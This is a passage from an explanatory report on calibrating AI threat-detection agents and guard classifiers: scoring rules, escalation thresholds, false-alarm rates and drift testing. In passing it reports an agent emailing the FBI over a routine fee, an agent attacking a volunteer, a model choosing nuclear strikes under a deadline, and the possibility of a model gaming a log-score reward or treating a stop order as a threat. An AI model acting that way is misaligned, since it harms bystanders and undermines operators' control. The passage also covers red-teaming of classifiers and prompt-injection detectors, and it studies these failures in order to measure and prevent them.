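| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The agent expects the smallest penalty if it states what it believes. This holds for any belief p, because the expected penalty equals

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

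The second part depends only on how uncertain the case is, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack the property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and a, without squaring, an agent that believed a risk was 20% would expect to lose 0.32 by stating 20% and only 0.20 by stating 0%. It would learn to state 0% for every risk it believed was below 50%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two rewards proposed that year, one of them based on an absolute difference, are not proper, so they don't necessarily teach a model to be well calibrated.

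### Training with calibration rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and admitting doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted the Brier penalty:

reward = y − (q − y)²,

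where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is now the model's confidence in its answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and being honest about it.

The choice of scoring rule also matters, because a model trained with the logarithmic score could gain by being wrong on purpose. This score is proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0.

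Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They measured its expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
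| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. It halved the error on unfamiliar questions, but the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy, typically 21 percentage points, would be far too large for an agent whose threshold is 2%. The tests also covered general knowledge, science and mathematics, not attacks. To use the method for threats, a builder would convert the confidence in each answer into a probability of attack, so that "harmless, 97% sure" becomes a 3% chance of attack.

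Later papers have found limits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that the reward encourages calibration but does not guarantee it. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training can only reinforce confidence values the model already produces. If the depot's agent only states 80%, 90% or 95%, it will never earn a reward for saying 3%, so the builder may first have to teach it to use the whole scale.

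When attacks are rare, a useless agent can score almost as well as a perfect one. The calibrated but useless agent that rates each of the depot's 1,000 drones at 1% has an average Brier penalty of just 0.0099, compared with 0 for a perfect agent. Training on a more even mix of cases gives the agent more to learn from, but the builder must then correct its probabilities for the true base rate.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a successor method that links the reward to the decision. The model receives a confidence target t with each question. The reward is y − t for answering, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and 0 for declining. Answering therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above t. The paper shows that adding up this score over every target from 0 to 1 gives half the reward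 that Damani and colleagues used. Their reward therefore treats all thresholds as equally important, which suits an agent with many possible responses. An agent with one dangerous response may do better with training concentrated around the threshold for that response.

### Handing over doubtful cases

Even an agent that reports its probabilities honestly will face some intermediate cases, where both acting and doing nothing are risky. It can pass these to a person. Suppose that a false alarm at the depot causes a loss of 50 units, an ignored attack 99 and a person's check 2. Passing the case to a person then has the lowest expected loss when the probability of attack is between about 2% and 96%. If the check causes a loss of 20, perhaps because the only guard has to leave the gate, the range shrinks to between about 20% and 60%. Both ranges assume that the person decides correctly and in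 time, which is unrealistic when a drone is ten seconds away.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how language models make this choice. Eight models predicted human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model also read how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that type. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or hand the case over, which the paper calls escalating.

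If a mistake costs c_w and a person's time costs c_l, the model should hand over when its chance of being right is below

1 − c_l/c_w.

If a mistake counts four times as much as a person's time, the threshold is 75%. The researchers estimated the threshold each model used in practice, meaning the accuracy at which it handed over half its cases when nobody had told it these weights.

| Model | Handed over half its cases at an accuracy of |
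|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A figure over 100% comes from extending a fitted line and means the model would hand over most cases even if the rule were always right. Neither a model's size nor its manufacturer predicted its threshold. An operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions would get an agent that acts in many situations where the old one asked.

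The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also wrong, usually too high, and averages hid some of the error. GPT-5-mini's overall estimate was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%, but for some kinds of cases its estimate was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the choices for the case where mistakes cost four times as much as a person's time.

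| Change | Correct choices, Qwen3.5-9B | Correct choices, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allow more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both more reasoning and stated costs. More reasoning improved its predictions but also made it hand over fewer decisions, and the stated costs had little effect until it could reason about them. Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers used worked answers that showed how to read off the accuracy, calculate the expected cost of a mistake and compare it with the cost of asking. Qwen then chose correctly in essentially every case, including on film recommendations, which were not in the fine-tuning data.

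That near-perfect score shows that the model learned the arithmetic. But the model had been given the probability that its judgement was right, which a defensive agent usually lacks. Without that number, the fine-tuned model made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time. A builder would therefore need to train calibration as well as the rule for handing over.

### False alarms in deployed classifiers

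Laboratories face the same choices with the classifiers that protect their own models. Anthropic's classifiers, which screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, are among the few with published rates on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first public version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 Claude conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next version flagged 0.05% of traffic when it ran alongside the live system.

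These figures are far below the false-alarm rates of guards on difficult test sets. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), for example, tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on 2,386 harmless security documents, many of which quote or discuss attacks.

| Classifier | What it screened | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 version | Live traffic | 0.38% |
| Anthropic, 2026 version | Live traffic | 0.05% |
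| Shire and Kim's best detector | Ordinary harmless prompts | 1.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small version | Harmless security documents | 21.3% |
| Shire and Kim's best detector | Harmless security prompts from public collections | 31.4% |

The classifiers detect different things, so the rates in the table can't be used to rank them. The table mainly shows how much the flag rate depends on the material. If one conversation in 1,000 resembles an attack and a guard wrongly flags 31% of those, these errors affect only 0.03% of all traffic. A guard with a low overall rate can therefore still wrongly flag security researchers or chemistry teachers at a high rate. The rates on live traffic also include real attacks, so the true false-alarm rates are somewhat lower. Even at a flag rate of 0.05%, a service with a million conversations a day would flag 500 of them.

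Part of the improvement came from having one classifier pass traffic to another. In one of the intermediate designs, a classifier that used little compute screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a stronger one, which made the decision. The first classifier's threshold could be low because its alarms did not block anyone. The 2026 version also evaluates each reply together with the request that prompted it, which provides evidence that the reply alone would not.

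### Whether narrowing lets more attacks through

The main objection to narrowing a guard's threat category is that the guard will miss more attacks. Testing this requires counting missed attacks as well as false alarms, and several studies report both. Li and Liu compared two ways of narrowing the same guard.

| Version of the guard | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before narrowing | 36% | 24% |
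| After a general method for suppressing shortcuts | 13% | 34% |
| After training on contrasting examples | 13% | 23% |

The objection holds for the general method, which removed the same false alarms but let through another tenth of the attacks. Contrasting examples avoided this increase in missed attacks, probably because they taught the guard when a trigger word is harmless rather than to ignore the word. Shire and Kim's extra examples likewise left F1 on ordinary data unchanged at 0.99, though F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.95 on specialised subjects such as law and medicine.

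Other tests show a clear trade-off between missing attacks and flagging harmless text. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on attacks hidden in long documents. When the documents were research papers under review, three detectors flagged every harmless paper and two missed every attack. Meta's first Prompt Guard missed 62% of attacks and flagged 4% of harmless papers, while its successor missed no attacks and flagged 75% of harmless papers. The trade-off also appears when developers widen a category. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding another detector to a system raised its false alarms on NotInject from 3 sentences to 13.

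Most of these tests used fixed sets of attacks, which favours narrowing. Once a guard accepts harmless sentences that contain "ignore", an attacker can write attacks that resemble those sentences. The best evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who paid people to keep looking for ways past the classifiers. The older design let through about 19 serious attacks per million attempts, and two newer ones about 9. The final version, which flagged only 0.05% of traffic, resisted attack best, and no one in over 1,700 hours found a method that got detailed answers to every forbidden question.

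Anthropic also changed the underlying models, the evidence and the number of stages, so narrowing alone did not produce that result. The result does show that false alarms and successful attacks can both fall, even when the attackers adapt. A builder who has only raised a threshold or suppressed a cue should expect the narrower version to miss some attacks that the old one caught, and should let people try to break it before switching.

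## Testing a threat judgement before and during use

Owners who switch to a narrower threat judgement need evidence that it does not classify harmless cases as threats, and that this will hold under pressure and after updates. They can measure how narrow the category is in ordinary conditions with a large enough set of harmless test cases. To find out whether it stays narrow, they have to vary the conditions and keep checking once the agent is in use.

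### How many harmless cases a test needs

An agent that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise them in use. If its true false-alarm rate is p, its chance of getting through n independent harmless cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If no false alarms occur in n harmless cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate at about 3/n. The rule works well when n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read about operations with no complications. To show that an agent's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, its owners need about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. If there is one false alarm, the bound rises to about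 4.7/n and they need about 47,000 cases.

For half of the online shop's alarms to be real, its detector could flag only about 1 harmless event in 50,000. Showing that it meets this limit takes 150,000 harmless events, which the shop's network produces in under four hours. The owners can run the new agent on live traffic without letting it act. People then have to check only the events it flags to count its false alarms.

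Smaller tests reveal little about rare errors. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts. Suppose its true rate of harmful answers is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, and both seemed equally likely before the test. The result cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 44%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms.

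A low error rate can still lead to a lot of harm. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of agents that act in sequences, concludes that a clean record can put a limit on overall risk only when combined with a model of how much harm failures do. At the fuel depot, 1 false alarm in 10,000 may be acceptable if the alarm turns on a floodlight but not if it triggers gunfire.

### Zero false alarms on NotInject

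Lek and colleagues found no false alarms when they tested LLaDA-Guard on NotInject's 339 harmless sentences, but this supports only the claim that its false-alarm rate on such sentences is below about 0.9%. NotInject has only 113 sentences for each number of trigger words, so the bound for each number is about 2.7%.

| Guard | False alarms with one trigger word (of 113) | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
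| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Granite Guardian | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Every guard that raised false alarms raised the most on sentences with three trigger words. Only Granite Guardian's increase is clearly too large to be chance. The other guards' counts are small, and all the guards were tested on the same sentences, so a few awkward ones could explain several of the alarms.

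ShieldGemma's perfect score overstates its overall performance. On Lek and colleagues' main tests, which included unsafe text, two of its three sizes had an average F1 of about 0.35, compared with 0.85 for LLaDA-Guard. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a detector built from fixed rules flagged only 1.5% of NotInject, compared with 42.8% for each of two learned detectors, but caught only 14% of direct attacks. Adding a language model to the rules raised the share of attacks caught to 74% and doubled the false alarms on NotInject.

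### Cases that resemble the agent's work

The 3/n rule applies only to cases like the ones in the test. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30% of the harmless results that tools returned to an agent in one benchmark and 67% in another. Several other detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the results in the first benchmark. A detector's record on ordinary text did not predict its record on tool results, but its ranking in one agent benchmark helped predict its ranking in the other. This is another reason to collect the harmless cases from the agent's own work.

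Owners should also count false alarms per task. An agent may read many tool results during one task, and a single false alarm can stop the task. ProtectAI v2's 30% false alarm rate would have stopped 69% of the tasks in the first benchmark.

The cases must be independent too. If a team writes 300 situations and has a language model reword each one 100 times, it has 30,000 prompts. But if all the versions of a situation succeed or fail together, the test contains only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1%, not 0.01%. Kaur adds that a model may recognise a test and adopt one strategy throughout, in which case more prompts add much less information than they would if the cases were independent.

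### Designing a pressure test

A pressure test presents the same harmless cases under different conditions. The definition of an attack stays the same throughout, and each condition has a control of similar length that applies no pressure.

| Condition | What the agent reads before the case | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Only the definition of an attack | The same again |
| Deadline | An order to decide within 30 seconds | A note giving the time of day |
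| After a real attack | A report of an attack that is over and has no link to the case | A report of a repaired fault |
| Late in a long task | The record of a long job with several setbacks | The record of an uneventful job |
| Combative instructions | "Don't let anyone push you around" | An instruction about layout |

The deadline matters because GPT-5.2 went from restraint to nuclear strikes in crisis games with a deadline. The long task imitates the conditions of the vending-machine failures, and the combative instructions imitate the persona file of the agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer.

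The controls show whether the agent's verdict changed because of the pressure or just because of the extra text. Wu and Shi (2026) used one in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, a study of how models explain people's behaviour. They gave Google's Gemma 4 12B a story about an employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and had it complete a sentence about why the employee acted as he did. Depending on how the story ended, 0% to 1% of the model's completions mentioned a wish to harm the colleagues, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added a control sentence about moving an armchair, it was between 0% and 7%.

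A model that almost never suspects malice in a plain test may therefore suspect it readily after a small change. In this experiment the model had good reason to suspect it, because a grudge is evidence about a motive. A pressure condition should contain no evidence about the case, which is hardest to arrange after a real attack because attacks often come in groups. If a recent attack doubles the odds of another, a well-calibrated agent should raise its estimate from 1% to about 2%, and only a larger rise indicates overreaction.

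Wu and Shi also tested whether Gemma had suspicions that its ratings did not show. For each motive, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. For the wish to harm, the probe's reading did not clearly differ from Gemma's own rating, so the rating did not seem to leave out a suspicion. Owners who can inspect an agent's activations could run the same check when it rates a threat as low. A low reading is weaker evidence than a high one, because the probe may miss information that the model stores in another form.

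The test cases should be new. The judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* rarely changed their verdicts on familiar material, so a test built from well-known examples could make an agent look steadier than it is. Each case also needs a fresh copy of the agent.

### Measuring the change

Some harmless cases look more like attacks than others. If the agent judged different cases under each condition, a harder batch could look like an effect of pressure. Using the same cases removes that problem. Let m be the number of cases that the agent flags only under pressure, k the number it flags only in the plain condition, and n the total. Then

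widening = (m − k)/n, with a standard error of about √(m + k)/n.

Suppose the agent flags 20 of 1,000 harmless cases in the plain condition and 50 under a deadline, with 15 cases flagged in both. Then 35 cases are flagged only under the deadline (m) and 5 only in the plain condition (k). The false-alarm rate has risen by 3 percentage points, plus or minus about 1.2. With a separate set of 1,000 cases for each condition, the margin would be about 1.6 points.

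Running the plain condition twice shows how much the verdicts vary by chance. The owners should then subtract the change under each control from the change under the matching pressure.

Lek and colleagues ran a paired test of this kind on guard models. They attached the same safe reply to a safe request and then to an unsafe one, and had each guard classify only the reply. Across 250 pairs, the unsafe request raised the share of replies that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe by 42 percentage points. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. NemoGuard, which has a separate template for classifying replies, was almost unaffected.

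The test also needs real attacks under the same conditions, because the harmless cases alone can't show whether pressure changed what the agent counts as an attack or only how readily it raises an alarm. The results below are invented. They use two measures from signal detection theory: d′ for how well the agent distinguishes attacks from harmless cases, and c for how readily it raises an alarm.

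| Condition | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 2% | 3.3 | 0.39 |
| Deadline | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 0 |
| Combative instructions | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Late in a long task | 75% | 1% | 3.0 | 0.83 |

Under the deadline, this agent separates attacks from harmless cases as well as before but raises an alarm on less evidence. The combative instructions make it flag five times as many harmless cases without catching any more attacks, and a wider threat category would have the same effect. Late in a long task, it now misses a quarter of the attacks but raises the fewest false alarms, so this condition would look best in a test without attacks.

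Pressure tests can also need fewer cases than plain ones. In an illustration by Kaur, an unsafe model fails a demanding test 90% of the time, while an acceptable one fails it 10% of the time. On ordinary prompts, their failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. Passing the demanding test once then provides as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts. But a test that both models fail 90% of the time provides no evidence, so the owners should try their scenarios on an agent they already trust.

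### Items modelled on a hostility questionnaire

Psychologists already have a way to write cases for such a test. In *The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ)*, Combs, Penn and colleagues (2007) wanted to measure the tendency to see hostility where there is none. They wrote 25 short descriptions of unpleasant events, and 200 students rated how intentional each one seemed, from 1 (accidental) to 7 (intentional). The researchers kept the five rated highest, the five rated lowest and the five closest to the midpoint. In one of the 15 items, the reader walks past a group of teenagers, who start to laugh.

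For each item, people write why the others acted that way and what they themselves would do. They also rate whether the act was deliberate, how angry it would make them and how much they would blame the others. Two trained raters then score the written answers for hostility and aggression on separate scales from 1 to 5.

| Type of event | Average hostility | Average aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 3.5 | 2.4 |
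| Ambiguous | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accidental | 1.1 | 1.3 |

These averages come from 322 students. Scores on the ambiguous events were most consistently related to paranoia, so those items are the most useful for detecting a bias. The accidental and intentional items show whether a person can recognise an obvious accident or an obvious attack.

A test for an agent could present the same event in three versions. Suppose files that the online shop's agent needs have disappeared. In the intentional version, a thief has logged in with a stolen password and deleted them. In the accidental version, a colleague apologises for a faulty clean-up program. In the ambiguous version, nobody has explained the loss. For each version, the agent states the cause, the probability of an attack and what it would do. Scoring the explanation separately from the action shows whether the agent's threat category is too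 broad or its response too strong.

No one appears to have published results from having a language model answer the questionnaire, but researchers have used models to score people's answers. In *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire using fine-tuned large language models*, Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on raters' scores for half of a group of people with and without brain injuries. On the other half, its scores correlated with the raters' average at 0.93 for hostility and 0.96 for aggression. On a separate group of students, the correlation for aggression in ambiguous situations was only 0.54, compared with 0.78 between two human raters. Owners who use a model to score an agent's answers should therefore have people check its scores on the ambiguous items.

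The questionnaire is more useful for comparing an agent's own scores, under different conditions or before and after an update, than for comparing them with the human averages. A sensible level of suspicion depends on how often attacks happen where the agent works, so the human averages are not a standard for agents.

### Anchor sets

If an agent's alarm rate rises during use, attacks may have increased, harmless activity may have changed, or the agent may be flagging activity it would previously have passed. To check for the last cause, the owners can run an anchor set, a collection of human-labelled cases, through the current agent at intervals. The cases and labels never change, so a lasting change in the verdicts must come from the agent.

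*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this method on language-model judges that grade answers and summaries written by other models. Companies use such judges to notice when a product gets worse, but a supplier can update the judge without telling them. Li chose 200 anchors and had the judge rescore one after every five ordinary items, then replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The switch shifted average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on answers and 4 of 60 on summaries.

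Frequent checking can cause false alarms. A common method compares recent scores with the original ones after every item and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and when applied to the answers, this method raised one in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's method resembles a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. It starts with a stake of 1 and, to detect a more generous judge, multiplies the stake after each anchor by

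1 + λ(g − g₀).

Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g₀ is its average at the start. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how often anyone checks it. Li ran ten such bets on the answers, two for each of five scores, so the total chance of a false alarm was at most 10%.

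In another experiment, Li told the judge to grade more strictly, which made the product seem to get worse. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the answers. In half of those runs the product really had got worse too, and the method is not designed to detect both changes at once.

The fuel depot's owners could compare their anchors with the live alarm rate.

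| Anchor verdicts | Live alarm rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No sign of a change |
| Steady | Rising | More attacks, or a new kind of harmless drone |
| More alarms on harmless anchors | Rising | The agent has changed, and the drones may have too |
| More alarms on harmless anchors | Steady | The agent has changed, but fewer drones now resemble the affected cases |

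Anchors near the boundary of the category are the most likely to reveal a change in the agent's judgement, because almost any version of the agent will recognise an obvious attack. The set should include both real attacks and harmless cases, and nobody should train the agent on it. If the agent has a long memory, the owners should run the anchors on a copy that includes the memory, since a fresh copy would not show how weeks of work have affected its judgement. They can also mix anchors into the cases that people label for the agent, because the labellers' standards may drift when attacks become rare.

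A fixed test set can reveal that an update has widened a threat category. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, adding a detector caused ten new false alarms on NotInject because the detector grouped synonyms too loosely. For example, a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration resembled an attempt to extract a model's hidden instructions.

Li warns that if people's own standard changes, the anchors' old labels stop being a valid reference until someone updates the set. At the depot, new anchors should be used alongside the old ones for a while before replacing them, so that the owners can tell whether the agent or the test has changed.

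### Signs in the logs

Between anchor checks, the agent's logs may show that its category is widening. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Other possible cause |
|---|---|
| Alarms rise but confirmed attacks do not | A new kind of harmless activity |
| The agent flags cases like those it used to pass | New information about those cases |
| Its reasons rely on delays, refusals or unfamiliar names | Missing data that would have given it better evidence |
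| It cites its own earlier verdicts as evidence | A real series of attacks by one person |
| It treats its operators or an order to stop as a threat | Someone has stolen an operator's account |
| It labels fewer cases "unexplained" and more as attacks | Better evidence about doubtful cases |
| People reverse more of its decisions | A stricter reviewer |

Before the vending-machine agent wrote to the FBI, it showed one of these signs by describing a routine $2 fee as unauthorised. A rule that paused the agent whenever it accused someone of a crime could have stopped the email. Since an agent can also justify a bad decision calmly, its owners should compare its decisions on similar cases from month to month.

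Detecting a small change in precision takes many alarms. If the share of alarms that are real falls from 50% to 40%, the owners need to check about 190 alarms from before the fall and 190 from after it to be confident that it wasn't chance. An agent that raises two alarms a week takes almost two years to produce 190, so its owners will learn more from anchors and from reading each alarm closely.
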